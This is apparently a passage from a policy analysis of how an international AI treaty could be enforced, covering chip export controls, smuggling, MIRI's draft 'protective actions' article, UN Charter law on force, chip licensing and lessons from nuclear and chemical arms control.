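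A more basic limit of the comparison with AI is that countries that gave up the old refrigerants could buy substitutes that did the same job. A government that wants superintelligence for military or economic dominance has no such alternative, so it may accept much larger trade losses.

### US chip controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Belfield calls these controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime, and points out that they rely on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. For four years, the controls had a large gap because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. In early November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described one leading Chinese developer's search for such capacity in Europe.

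A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule will prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main provisions:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
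- The rule applies worldwide, and also covers a later change of use by someone who had no part in the original sale.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies.

"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 is rated at 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, with chips in linked data centres counted together. At 40 per cent efficiency, that many chips would take about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would therefore hamper a frontier developer, but it would not enforce a ceiling as low as the one in MIRI's draft.

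#### Rented and smuggled chips

Renting had become a major source of computing for Chinese companies. Huxiu's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), a feature on a Chinese technology site, cites an estimate that these companies could remotely use about a million H100-equivalents, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. It also describes four engineers who flew in March 2025 with 80 terabytes of data in their suitcases from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, where their employer had rented about 300 servers.

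The scale of smuggling is much less certain, partly because smuggling can be hard to tell from rental. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on behalf of Alibaba. Chips used this way never have to enter China. The new US rule includes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable. Because chips can be used on behalf of a company in another country, treaty inspectors would need to know who is using them as well as where they are.

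#### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Early evidence suggests delays in model releases. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026 but may now have to wait until 2027. One source attributed part of the delay to American companies' success in preventing distillation of their models. Lim (2026) reports in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* that DeepSeek also cut off long conversations and limited daily use for free users. Reports of those limits appeared in November, so they are better evidence of an existing shortage than of the new rule's effect.

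Chinese companies are also adapting. Z.AI released a smaller, 750-billion-parameter model and says a new design lets it match models three or four times the size. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips.

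A six-month delay can be valuable if other states use it to negotiate or prepare a response. But it does little to persuade China to accept limits, because the American controls were not designed for that. China cannot get the controls lifted by capping its training runs, whereas a country that had not joined the Montreal Protocol could avoid the trade bans by complying with its terms.

### When a club grows and when it splits

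A government deciding whether to join compares membership with its prospects outside. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models this as a choice between an agreement and a race. A simplified version shows how pressure works. Suppose that the agreement is worth 1 to a government, that losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0, and that a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the government would otherwise win with probability *p*, joining is the better choice when

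*p* × 0.8 × (value of winning) < 1

A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning joins unless victory is worth more than about 1.6 times as much as the agreement. A laggard with a 20 per cent chance joins unless victory is worth more than 6.3 times as much. Denying a country chips lowers its chance of winning, and sharing benefits raises the value of joining. The paper finds that even the leader might plausibly join, and that the laggard could offer it concessions if an equal deal were not attractive enough.

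Denying chips to countries outside the treaty works best while few companies can make them. MIRI's team argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders' position would get worse each year as their existing chips wore out. This would give them a strong reason to join, and each new member would leave the remaining outsiders with fewer places to buy chips.

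A club that excluded China would speed up the construction of a second chip supply chain, because China has an emerging chip industry and a market large enough to support it. Once that supply chain existed, China could sell chips to other countries outside the club, and the threat of denying them chips would be much weaker. An embargo by one bloc can therefore gain time but may use up the leverage that a later treaty would need.

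Exclusion can also strain the group that imposes it. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

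Even a broad coalition could slowly lose its advantage if outsiders developed better algorithms and hardware. MIRI's team thinks this would take a state with little computing power many years. Companies inside the coalition might also lobby against the coalition if less regulated foreign competitors took their customers. This risk is the team's main reason for wanting import bans on AI services.

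### Whether these regimes lock in the leaders' advantage

A country without frontier developers could reasonably object that the leading countries are writing the rules to keep their lead. MIRI's draft gives this objection some support. The United States and China would control its Executive Council at first, and the Council must approve any sale of chip-making equipment, so a member without chip factories might never get them, even if it complies with the treaty.

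Scher and colleagues can reply that the leading countries would give up more than anyone else. The ban on large training runs would apply to those countries too, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan. The restriction on equipment protects incumbents, but it also guards against a member that builds up a chip industry and then leaves.

These replies answer the charge about future models better than the one about existing power. During a halt, American and Chinese companies would keep their data centres and continue selling the best models that existed before the agreement. The objection is stronger against MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, whose members would continue frontier development while asking everyone else to stop.

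Drafters could reduce the imbalance without weakening the limits. They could let any country that passed the same inspections buy chips, as Belfield proposes, and guarantee poorer members a fixed amount of computing power instead of leaving it to the founders' goodwill. The draft invites all parties to a review conference every three years, but only the Council can amend the text. Giving other members a vote on access to chips and benefits would make the agreement fairer without letting them loosen the ban on training.

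### What a small state could gain by hosting banned work

A small country outside the agreement could let developers do what other countries forbid. It might gain investment, tax revenue, skilled immigrants and early access to a powerful model. Member governments might also secretly move research there, which is one reason MIRI's team worries about even small gaps in membership.

Malaysia gives some idea of the sums involved, although the data centres there were not breaking any AI treaty. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) counts 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 alone. According to Huxiu, computing equipment in Johor drew 10 megawatts of power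 in 2021 and 900 in 2025.

Malaysia responded quickly to American pressure. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that by 13 November, before the new rule came out, banks had halted about half of the financing deals for planned data centres, and the government said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Within a week of the rule taking effect, Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). A host that depends on imported chips and foreign loans is easy to deter, because lenders may withdraw as soon as they expect restrictions.

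A state that hosted only researchers would be harder to deter, since a small team working on algorithms might need few chips and little money. Here MIRI's team relies on rules that apply to people abroad. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to support banned research anywhere with money, teaching or equipment, and a researcher who moved to a non-party to continue such research would risk arrest. Members would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-parties, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire.

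These measures would not reach the host's own citizens, or researchers who never planned to return. The host would still risk financial sanctions, visa bans and, under MIRI's draft, military action. A government already under heavy sanctions would have less to lose from the first two, and might be the most willing to take the offer.

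## Seizure and force, against great powers and small states

If a government is willing to accept sanctions, other states can stop its AI project only by seizing or destroying its chips. Most treaty designs omit such measures. MIRI's 2025 draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, devotes Article XII to them and calls them "Protective Actions".

### What Article XII allows

A party may act when there is "credible evidence" that a government, a company or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the draft, or is about to try. Even if the target has not joined the agreement, the party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chip clusters, or use military action to disable or destroy hardware.

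It does not need permission. The Executive Council can recommend protective actions, but any party may also act alone, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. The article sets these limits:

- Protective actions are a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", milder measures come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must limit harm to civilians where practical.
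- The party may not use the action to take territory, change a government or extract resources.
- The party must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that explains the purpose, names the targets and sets out when the action will stop.
- The action must end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or the acting party decides that the threat has passed.

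In return, the other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. If the Council finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond as it would to any other breach.

These limits would restrain a careful government more than a hasty one. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass the draft's training ceiling in a little over two days, so most serious breaches would be time-sensitive and a party could skip the milder steps. The public statement must name the targets but can omit the evidence. Even evidence presented in advance can be wrong, as was the United States' evidence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

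The trigger is also wide, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits aims at superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. A country that secretly trained a similar model under the agreement would meet the test, although anyone can already download R1. The main limit on the use of force would then be the requirement that it be proportionate.

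The promise not to retaliate has a similar weakness. It covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and a government whose data centre has just been attacked will decide for itself whether the attack met them, before the Council rules.

### What the UN Charter allows

*Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (October 2026), a post on the blog Future of Citizenship, examines the international law on using force to stop rogue AI. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

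As Just Security points out, the International Court of Justice has affirmed that the ban on force applies to all weapons, whatever their technology. A cyberattack that physically wrecked a data centre would therefore probably count as force, though lawyers disagree about one that only corrupted a training run.

Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to armed attacks, and neither training a model nor building a weapon is one.

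Many governments accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, while others insist that the attack must have begun. The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that may take months and may not produce a dangerous system does not fit that description. The worst danger that Scher and colleagues describe, a developer losing control of its own system, is also one that nobody intends.

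Article XII applies the word "imminently" to the forbidden work, so the target need only be about to start a project, whereas the test in the law of self-defence is whether the target is about to attack.

A looser reading of the law would help the draft. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging whether an attack is imminent by several factors, including the likely scale of the harm and whether there would be another chance to prevent it. A state could then argue that the last chance to stop a superintelligence comes during training, because nobody could stop it afterwards. But Bethlehem was writing about terrorist groups, and the same reasoning could justify bombing almost any weapons programme. The Security Council rejected a similar claim when it condemned Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor. The attacker would also have to show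 that this training run was the last chance, when nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence requires.

Article XII is best understood as a political promise among its members, with a weak legal basis for strikes on a member that objects and almost none for strikes on a non-member. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, and signing Article XII might count as such an invitation, given in advance. But the government would withdraw it by the time the bombers took off. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter also override its other treaties. Non-members have given no consent at all.

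The secure legal route is through the Security Council, which can act against a threat to peace without waiting for an imminent attack. It can also make general rules, as it did in 2004 when it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A similar resolution on unauthorised superintelligence would give later enforcement a firmer legal basis, if the permanent members passed it before any of them was the suspect. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues more generally that technology leaders' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

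### Which states others can coerce

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that signatories may need military force if "any nation-state is determined to press ahead". Such force is easiest to imagine against a small country that has already bought enough chips abroad for a dangerous training run.

Taking those chips is harder than destroying them. NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a site with 10,000 H100s contains 1,250 servers weighing some 160 tonnes. Soldiers would have to hold the building while technicians disconnected and loaded the servers. An air strike would take minutes, but it could kill the staff, and it would come too late if someone had already copied the finished model. The best time to seize the chips is before delivery, but boarding a foreign ship on the high seas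 normally requires the consent of the country whose flag it flies.

A country's size matters less than who would defend the target. A data centre in a small country may belong to an American company or serve a Chinese one, and some poor countries have nuclear weapons.

| Target | Denial of chips | Military attack | Security Council action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer with no powerful ally | Effective over time | Feasible | Possible |
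| Small importer that a permanent member protects | Effective unless the ally supplies it | Risks war with the ally | The ally can veto it |
| Russia | Effective over time, unless China supplies it | Risks nuclear war | Russia can veto it |
| United States or China | Slow, because both already have large stocks of chips | Risks nuclear war | Each can veto it |

A force clause that names no countries would therefore fall mainly on those in the first row. Their governments would notice this before signing.

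### How the United States and China could block the Council

The two leading powers can also veto decisions of the draft's Executive Council, because Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions. Article X repeats this requirement for challenge inspections. Article XI, which covers findings of a breach, has no voting rule, so Article III's rule presumably applies, although the draft does not define "proactive". Nothing requires an accused member to abstain.

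If China suspected that the United States was training a banned model at a military site in Nevada, the United States could veto an inspection. If it allowed one, it could still object to individual inspectors, because the inspected state must approve the team. It could then veto a finding of breach, which would block the extra monitoring, surrender of hardware and call for sanctions that could otherwise follow.

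But the veto covers only the Council's own actions. Article XII would still let China sabotage the Nevada site on its own evidence. If the Council then had to decide whether China had acted properly, China could veto a finding against itself.

The result is backwards, because each great power can block an inspection that might have cleared it, while the other great power keeps the right to attack it without a vote.

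Scher and colleagues would reduce this danger by giving both governments everything the treaty's technical body learns. The draft also forbids parties to interfere with one another's satellites or conceal sites from them. The two governments might therefore settle many suspicions without the Council. Neither would be likely to sign a treaty that let others outvote it.

A different voting rule could still help. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. The AI council has only two members, so it would first need to admit others who could vote, as the draft allows. Inspectors would then have a right to enter the Nevada site, and a refusal would be evidence, but the rule would not stop the training run.

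### What could bind a great power instead

Outside control over a great power's chips is possible only if that power accepts it while it still wants the agreement. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues list three ways to arrange this, but the draft itself includes none of them.

Mutual off-switches would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters, potentially within minutes and without killing anyone. They would also be powerful weapons. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could disable the data centres that American banks and hospitals relied on, even if Washington had kept every promise about AI. Because the shutdown would be permanent, a false alarm would also be very expensive. Each country would have reason to look for a way to disconnect the switch on its own clusters, so inspectors would have to keep checking that the switches were still connected.

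Shared licences work the other way, because a locked chip shuts down unless several states keep renewing their approval. The system reacts only as fast as the licences expire:

10⁶ H100-equivalents × 0.5 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A country with a million H100-equivalents and a daily licence could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the licence expired and its chips stopped, roughly twice the estimated computing used to train GPT-4. With a monthly licence it could perform thirty times as much. Frequent renewal limits how much computing the country could do, but it also gives the licensors more chances to disrupt honest users.

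The number of approvals required also matters. If every licensor had to agree, any one of them could blackmail the rest. Suppose instead that five states, including the United States and China, issued licences and a chip needed approval from three of them. China alone could not shut down American chips, but China and the other three states could do it together, because Washington's approval alone would not be enough to keep the chips running. Both great powers would have to trust the other licensors to judge fairly, so the choice of those states matters as much as the technology. Licensing would also not cover older chips that had no lock.

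Sites in third countries, which Plan A also uses, need no new hardware. The legal position is much better than under Article XII, because a host that sends its own police into a building on its territory is not using force against another state. But the host might be allied with the violator or afraid of it, and governments would be reluctant to put military computing abroad.

All three measures could stop known chips. Against hidden ones, they would leave a great power's rivals with sabotage or war.

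### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals already restrain each other in this way, a situation they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that saw a competitor approaching dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and go on to physical attacks on data centres. Since each side expects this, neither should gain from a bid for dominance. The three recommend making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

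Sabotage is attractive because it needs no vote, inspector or foreign-controlled off switch. Threatening it may also be more believable than threatening nuclear war, since a government could damage a training run without admitting it. But cyberattacks would often cause only a short delay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack that crashed the run might set them back only hours or days unless it also corrupted the copies. A physical attack would do longer-lasting damage but be much more dangerous between nuclear powers.

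Deterrence also needs a line both sides can recognise. "Approaching dominance" is a matter of opinion, and a government that misjudged it might attack too early or too late. A treaty can set a clearer line, such as a ceiling on training compute, and inspections can show who has crossed it. Threatened sabotage therefore works better as a backup to an agreement than as a replacement for one. The threat also poses a legal problem, because the UN Charter bans threatening unlawful force as well as using it.

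### The argument that strong enforcement is unnecessary

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that treaty designers worry too much about punishment. They object to proposals like that of MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in TIME that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous to the racers that informed governments would not want to cheat on a treaty.

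Their argument takes the case for racing at its word. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including over nuclear powers. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, three dangers stand between a state and victory:

1. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. In one series of war games, the states that were behind in the race regularly went to war.
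2. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of it.
3. The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers restraint as long as the other shows it. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

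10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so *q* > 1/9

A government would therefore hold back even if it saw only a 12 per cent chance that its rival would do the same. With stakes like these, even quite poor monitoring can keep the peace.

Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit.

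The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8 points, a government would need to be at least 33 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before restraint became the better choice. At 9.5 points it would need to be 67 per cent confident, and at 10 or more no amount of trust would be enough. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks the prize could be tremendous if the AI turned out to share human values, and that any agreement would be vulnerable to cheating.

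In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If both outcomes are equally bad, a government that cares only about survival goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to put the chance of Chinese cheating below 10 per cent, which requires very good monitoring. Adding the risks of war and of a coup at home would relax that requirement, but only if leaders took those risks seriously.

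Manheim proposes a public agreement to punish cheating by more than the cheat gains, because some cheats may escape. If cheating were worth 5 points more than compliance and half of all cheats escaped, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points to deter them. However, it may be impossible to punish a state that already has superintelligence. Manheim responds that the agreement would give the superintelligence itself instructions for remedying the cheating that created it, which helps only if the system gives weight to such agreements.

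The case against strong enforcement also depends on governments being well informed, acting rationally and putting survival first. Katzke and Futerman take these assumptions from their opponents without defending them. President Trump's rejection of global control in September 2026 suggests that the US government does not yet see superintelligence as a threat to its own survival. A government could also end up in a race without choosing one, because companies build stronger models for profit. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but acknowledge that better algorithms or training across many sites could change that.

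They think the prospect of war "may be enforcement enough". That is a reason to leave strikes out of a treaty, but enforcement would still depend on rivals being able and willing to strike.

### Whether leaving force unwritten removes it

Any proposal that aims to stop every state from building superintelligence may need force against a state that has its own chips. This includes the proposals for compute caps and monopoly laboratories whose texts never mention force. Only proposals with narrower aims, such as protecting members' markets or buying time, can do without it.

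Great powers can use seizure or force against a small state with no protector, whether or not the treaty grants that power. Granting it adds little against the United States or China, because neither could attack the other's data centres without risking a nuclear war. An agreement between those two should therefore depend mainly on locks, switches or foreign sites that both accept at the start, and on both continuing to want the deal.

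More governments would sign a treaty that has no clause on force, and none could cite it as an excuse for an unrelated war. But such a treaty also sets no limits on force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause on air strikes, and states have bombed nuclear sites anyway. Scher and colleagues included Article XII partly to restrict when and how states attack.

Drafters could keep those restrictions without granting permission to use force. The treaty could say that it authorises no force beyond what the UN Charter allows, and require any party that uses force against an AI project to publish its targets, its evidence and the conditions under which it will stop. The evidence rule would be new, and it would matter most to a wrongly accused country.

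## What the arms-control record shows

Governments have already used most of these powers against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They have sent inspectors, cut off trade, supervised the destruction of weapons and bombed reactors. Licensing is the only one with little international history. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect a reactor but cannot forbid a country to build one, a power the Baruch Plan would have given its proposed Authority.

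### Monitoring under three treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. For two decades, inspectors looked mainly at the sites governments had declared. Iraq passed these inspections while running a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that makes it much easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites.

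*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked. The strongest systems, including IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, have no known major failures. Weaker systems repeatedly missed secret sites, although the programmes involved were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. These results are encouraging, but the strongest systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would omit any programme that nobody has found.

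The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right on paper, the challenge inspection, which only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can block. By 2021, twenty-four years after the convention took effect, no member had demanded one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but did not demand an inspection. Governments may fear that inspectors will find nothing and so clear a guilty state, or that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.

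Some governments have used force without trying an inspection first. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target.

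The Chemical Weapons Convention's other procedures are slow by the standards of AI. A member that still has doubts 60 days after asking the council for clarification can request a special session of all the members. It can do so sooner if the matter is urgent. In 60 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 26 times the computing that MIRI's draft agreement allows for one training run.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, gives its members no right to inspect one another. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The United States suspected a breach and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but no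 inspector could investigate. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

### Sanctions on North Korea and Iran

In 1992, IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection the following year and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, then collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, thirteen years after refusing the inspection.

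The United Nations imposed sanctions on North Korea only after its first nuclear test, and the country has tested five more bombs since. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but the inspectors have not returned.

Sanctions achieved more against Iran. The Security Council imposed them from 2006, and American and European measures roughly halved Iran's oil exports in 2012. Iran accepted limits in 2013 and again in the 2015 nuclear deal. Sanctions probably helped produce the agreement, but they took years, and in the meantime Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to more than 19,000 by 2015.

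The 2015 deal also included a way around the veto, called "snapback". If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so no member could use its veto to protect the accused country from sanctions. France, Germany and Britain used this procedure, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal* (2026). They freeze Iranian assets abroad and ban arms deals, among other measures.

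Snapback restored the sanctions but not a way to monitor them. They were supposed to come with a panel of independent experts who would report violations. Council members had to agree unanimously on who would serve, and they never did (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Russia considers the return of the sanctions illegal. Its veto in 2024 ended the equivalent monitoring for North Korea.

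An AI agreement could copy the snapback mechanism so that a chip embargo begins automatically after a complaint. Its drafters should appoint the monitors in advance. Otherwise, a state that opposes the embargo can block their appointment, leaving nobody to report on smuggling.

### Supervised destruction in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles, then let inspectors remove or destroy them. A comprehensive trade embargo stayed in place while the inspectors worked. These powers went far beyond those in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

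Iraq hid documents, blocked inspectors and denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Even so, the inspectors supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and the IAEA removed the last of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material in 1994. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no stockpiles left and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

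Iraq's disarmament is the best evidence that outsiders can disarm an unwilling government, but the conditions were unusual. Iraq had just lost a war, no permanent member of the UN Security Council protected it, and the inspectors had more than seven years. No treaty could guarantee these conditions in advance, least of all against a nuclear power. The embargo on Iraq also caused great hardship among civilians.

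Great powers have allowed supervised destruction of their weapons when both sides wanted it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from the other side watching. The treaty provided no comparably strong way to respond to a breach. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, failed to change Russia's behaviour, and left the treaty in 2019.

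Chemical disarmament shows a similar limit. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and surrendered the stocks it declared. But Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that investigators later held its forces responsible for chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the convention's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the attacks.

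### Force against Iraq and Iran

In June 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. The strike removed one route to a bomb, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret effort to enrich uranium, the same programme that inspectors missed until 1991. Historians disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi weapon or made the government more determined to build one. A similar Israeli strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have worked better, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

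The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 because it had stopped cooperating with inspectors. The inspectors left just before the attack, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. During that time, nobody could show that the earlier disarmament had largely succeeded. The gap in inspections made it easier for the United States to go to war in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed.

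The attacks on Iran have had a similar effect on monitoring. Iran told the IAEA on 12 June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States joined later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

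Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. But Iran has not disclosed what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the attack it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for perhaps ten bombs if enriched further. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but by November 2026 the agency had been unable to carry one out for seventeen months.

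Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under fire in the war that followed, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June, American officials described a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). By September the war had reached a stalemate.

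That month, the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, over an older investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Iran denied any breach and blamed the attacks for its refusal to admit inspectors.

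In November, Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president threatened more strikes. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) also reports that the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Paying informants is a poor substitute for the regular inspections that Iran allowed before the war.

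Iran may have used the attacks as an excuse, since it had already restricted inspections before them. Either way, a state that bombs a suspected site should expect inspectors to lose access to the others. This would harm an AI agreement more if the violator had hidden chips, because the strike might leave the chips intact and end the inspections that could find them.

### How strong the targets were and how long they had

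| Case | Target | Time available | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Superpower with a veto | Well over a decade | The treaty allowed complaints to the Security Council, but no inspections |
| North Korea | Poor, but China is its main trading partner | 13 years from refusing an inspection to its first test | Security Council sanctions, after it had left the treaty |
| Iran, sanctions from 2006 | Regional power without nuclear weapons | 9 years before the 2015 deal | Security Council, outside the treaty |
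| Iran, sanctions from 2025 | Regional power, with support from Russia and China | More than a year so far | Snapback, agreed in the 2015 deal |
| Iraq, disarmament from 1991 | Defeated and under embargo | More than 7 years | Security Council ceasefire terms |
| Iraq, strike in 1981 | No nuclear weapons | The reactor was not yet operating | Used outside the treaty |
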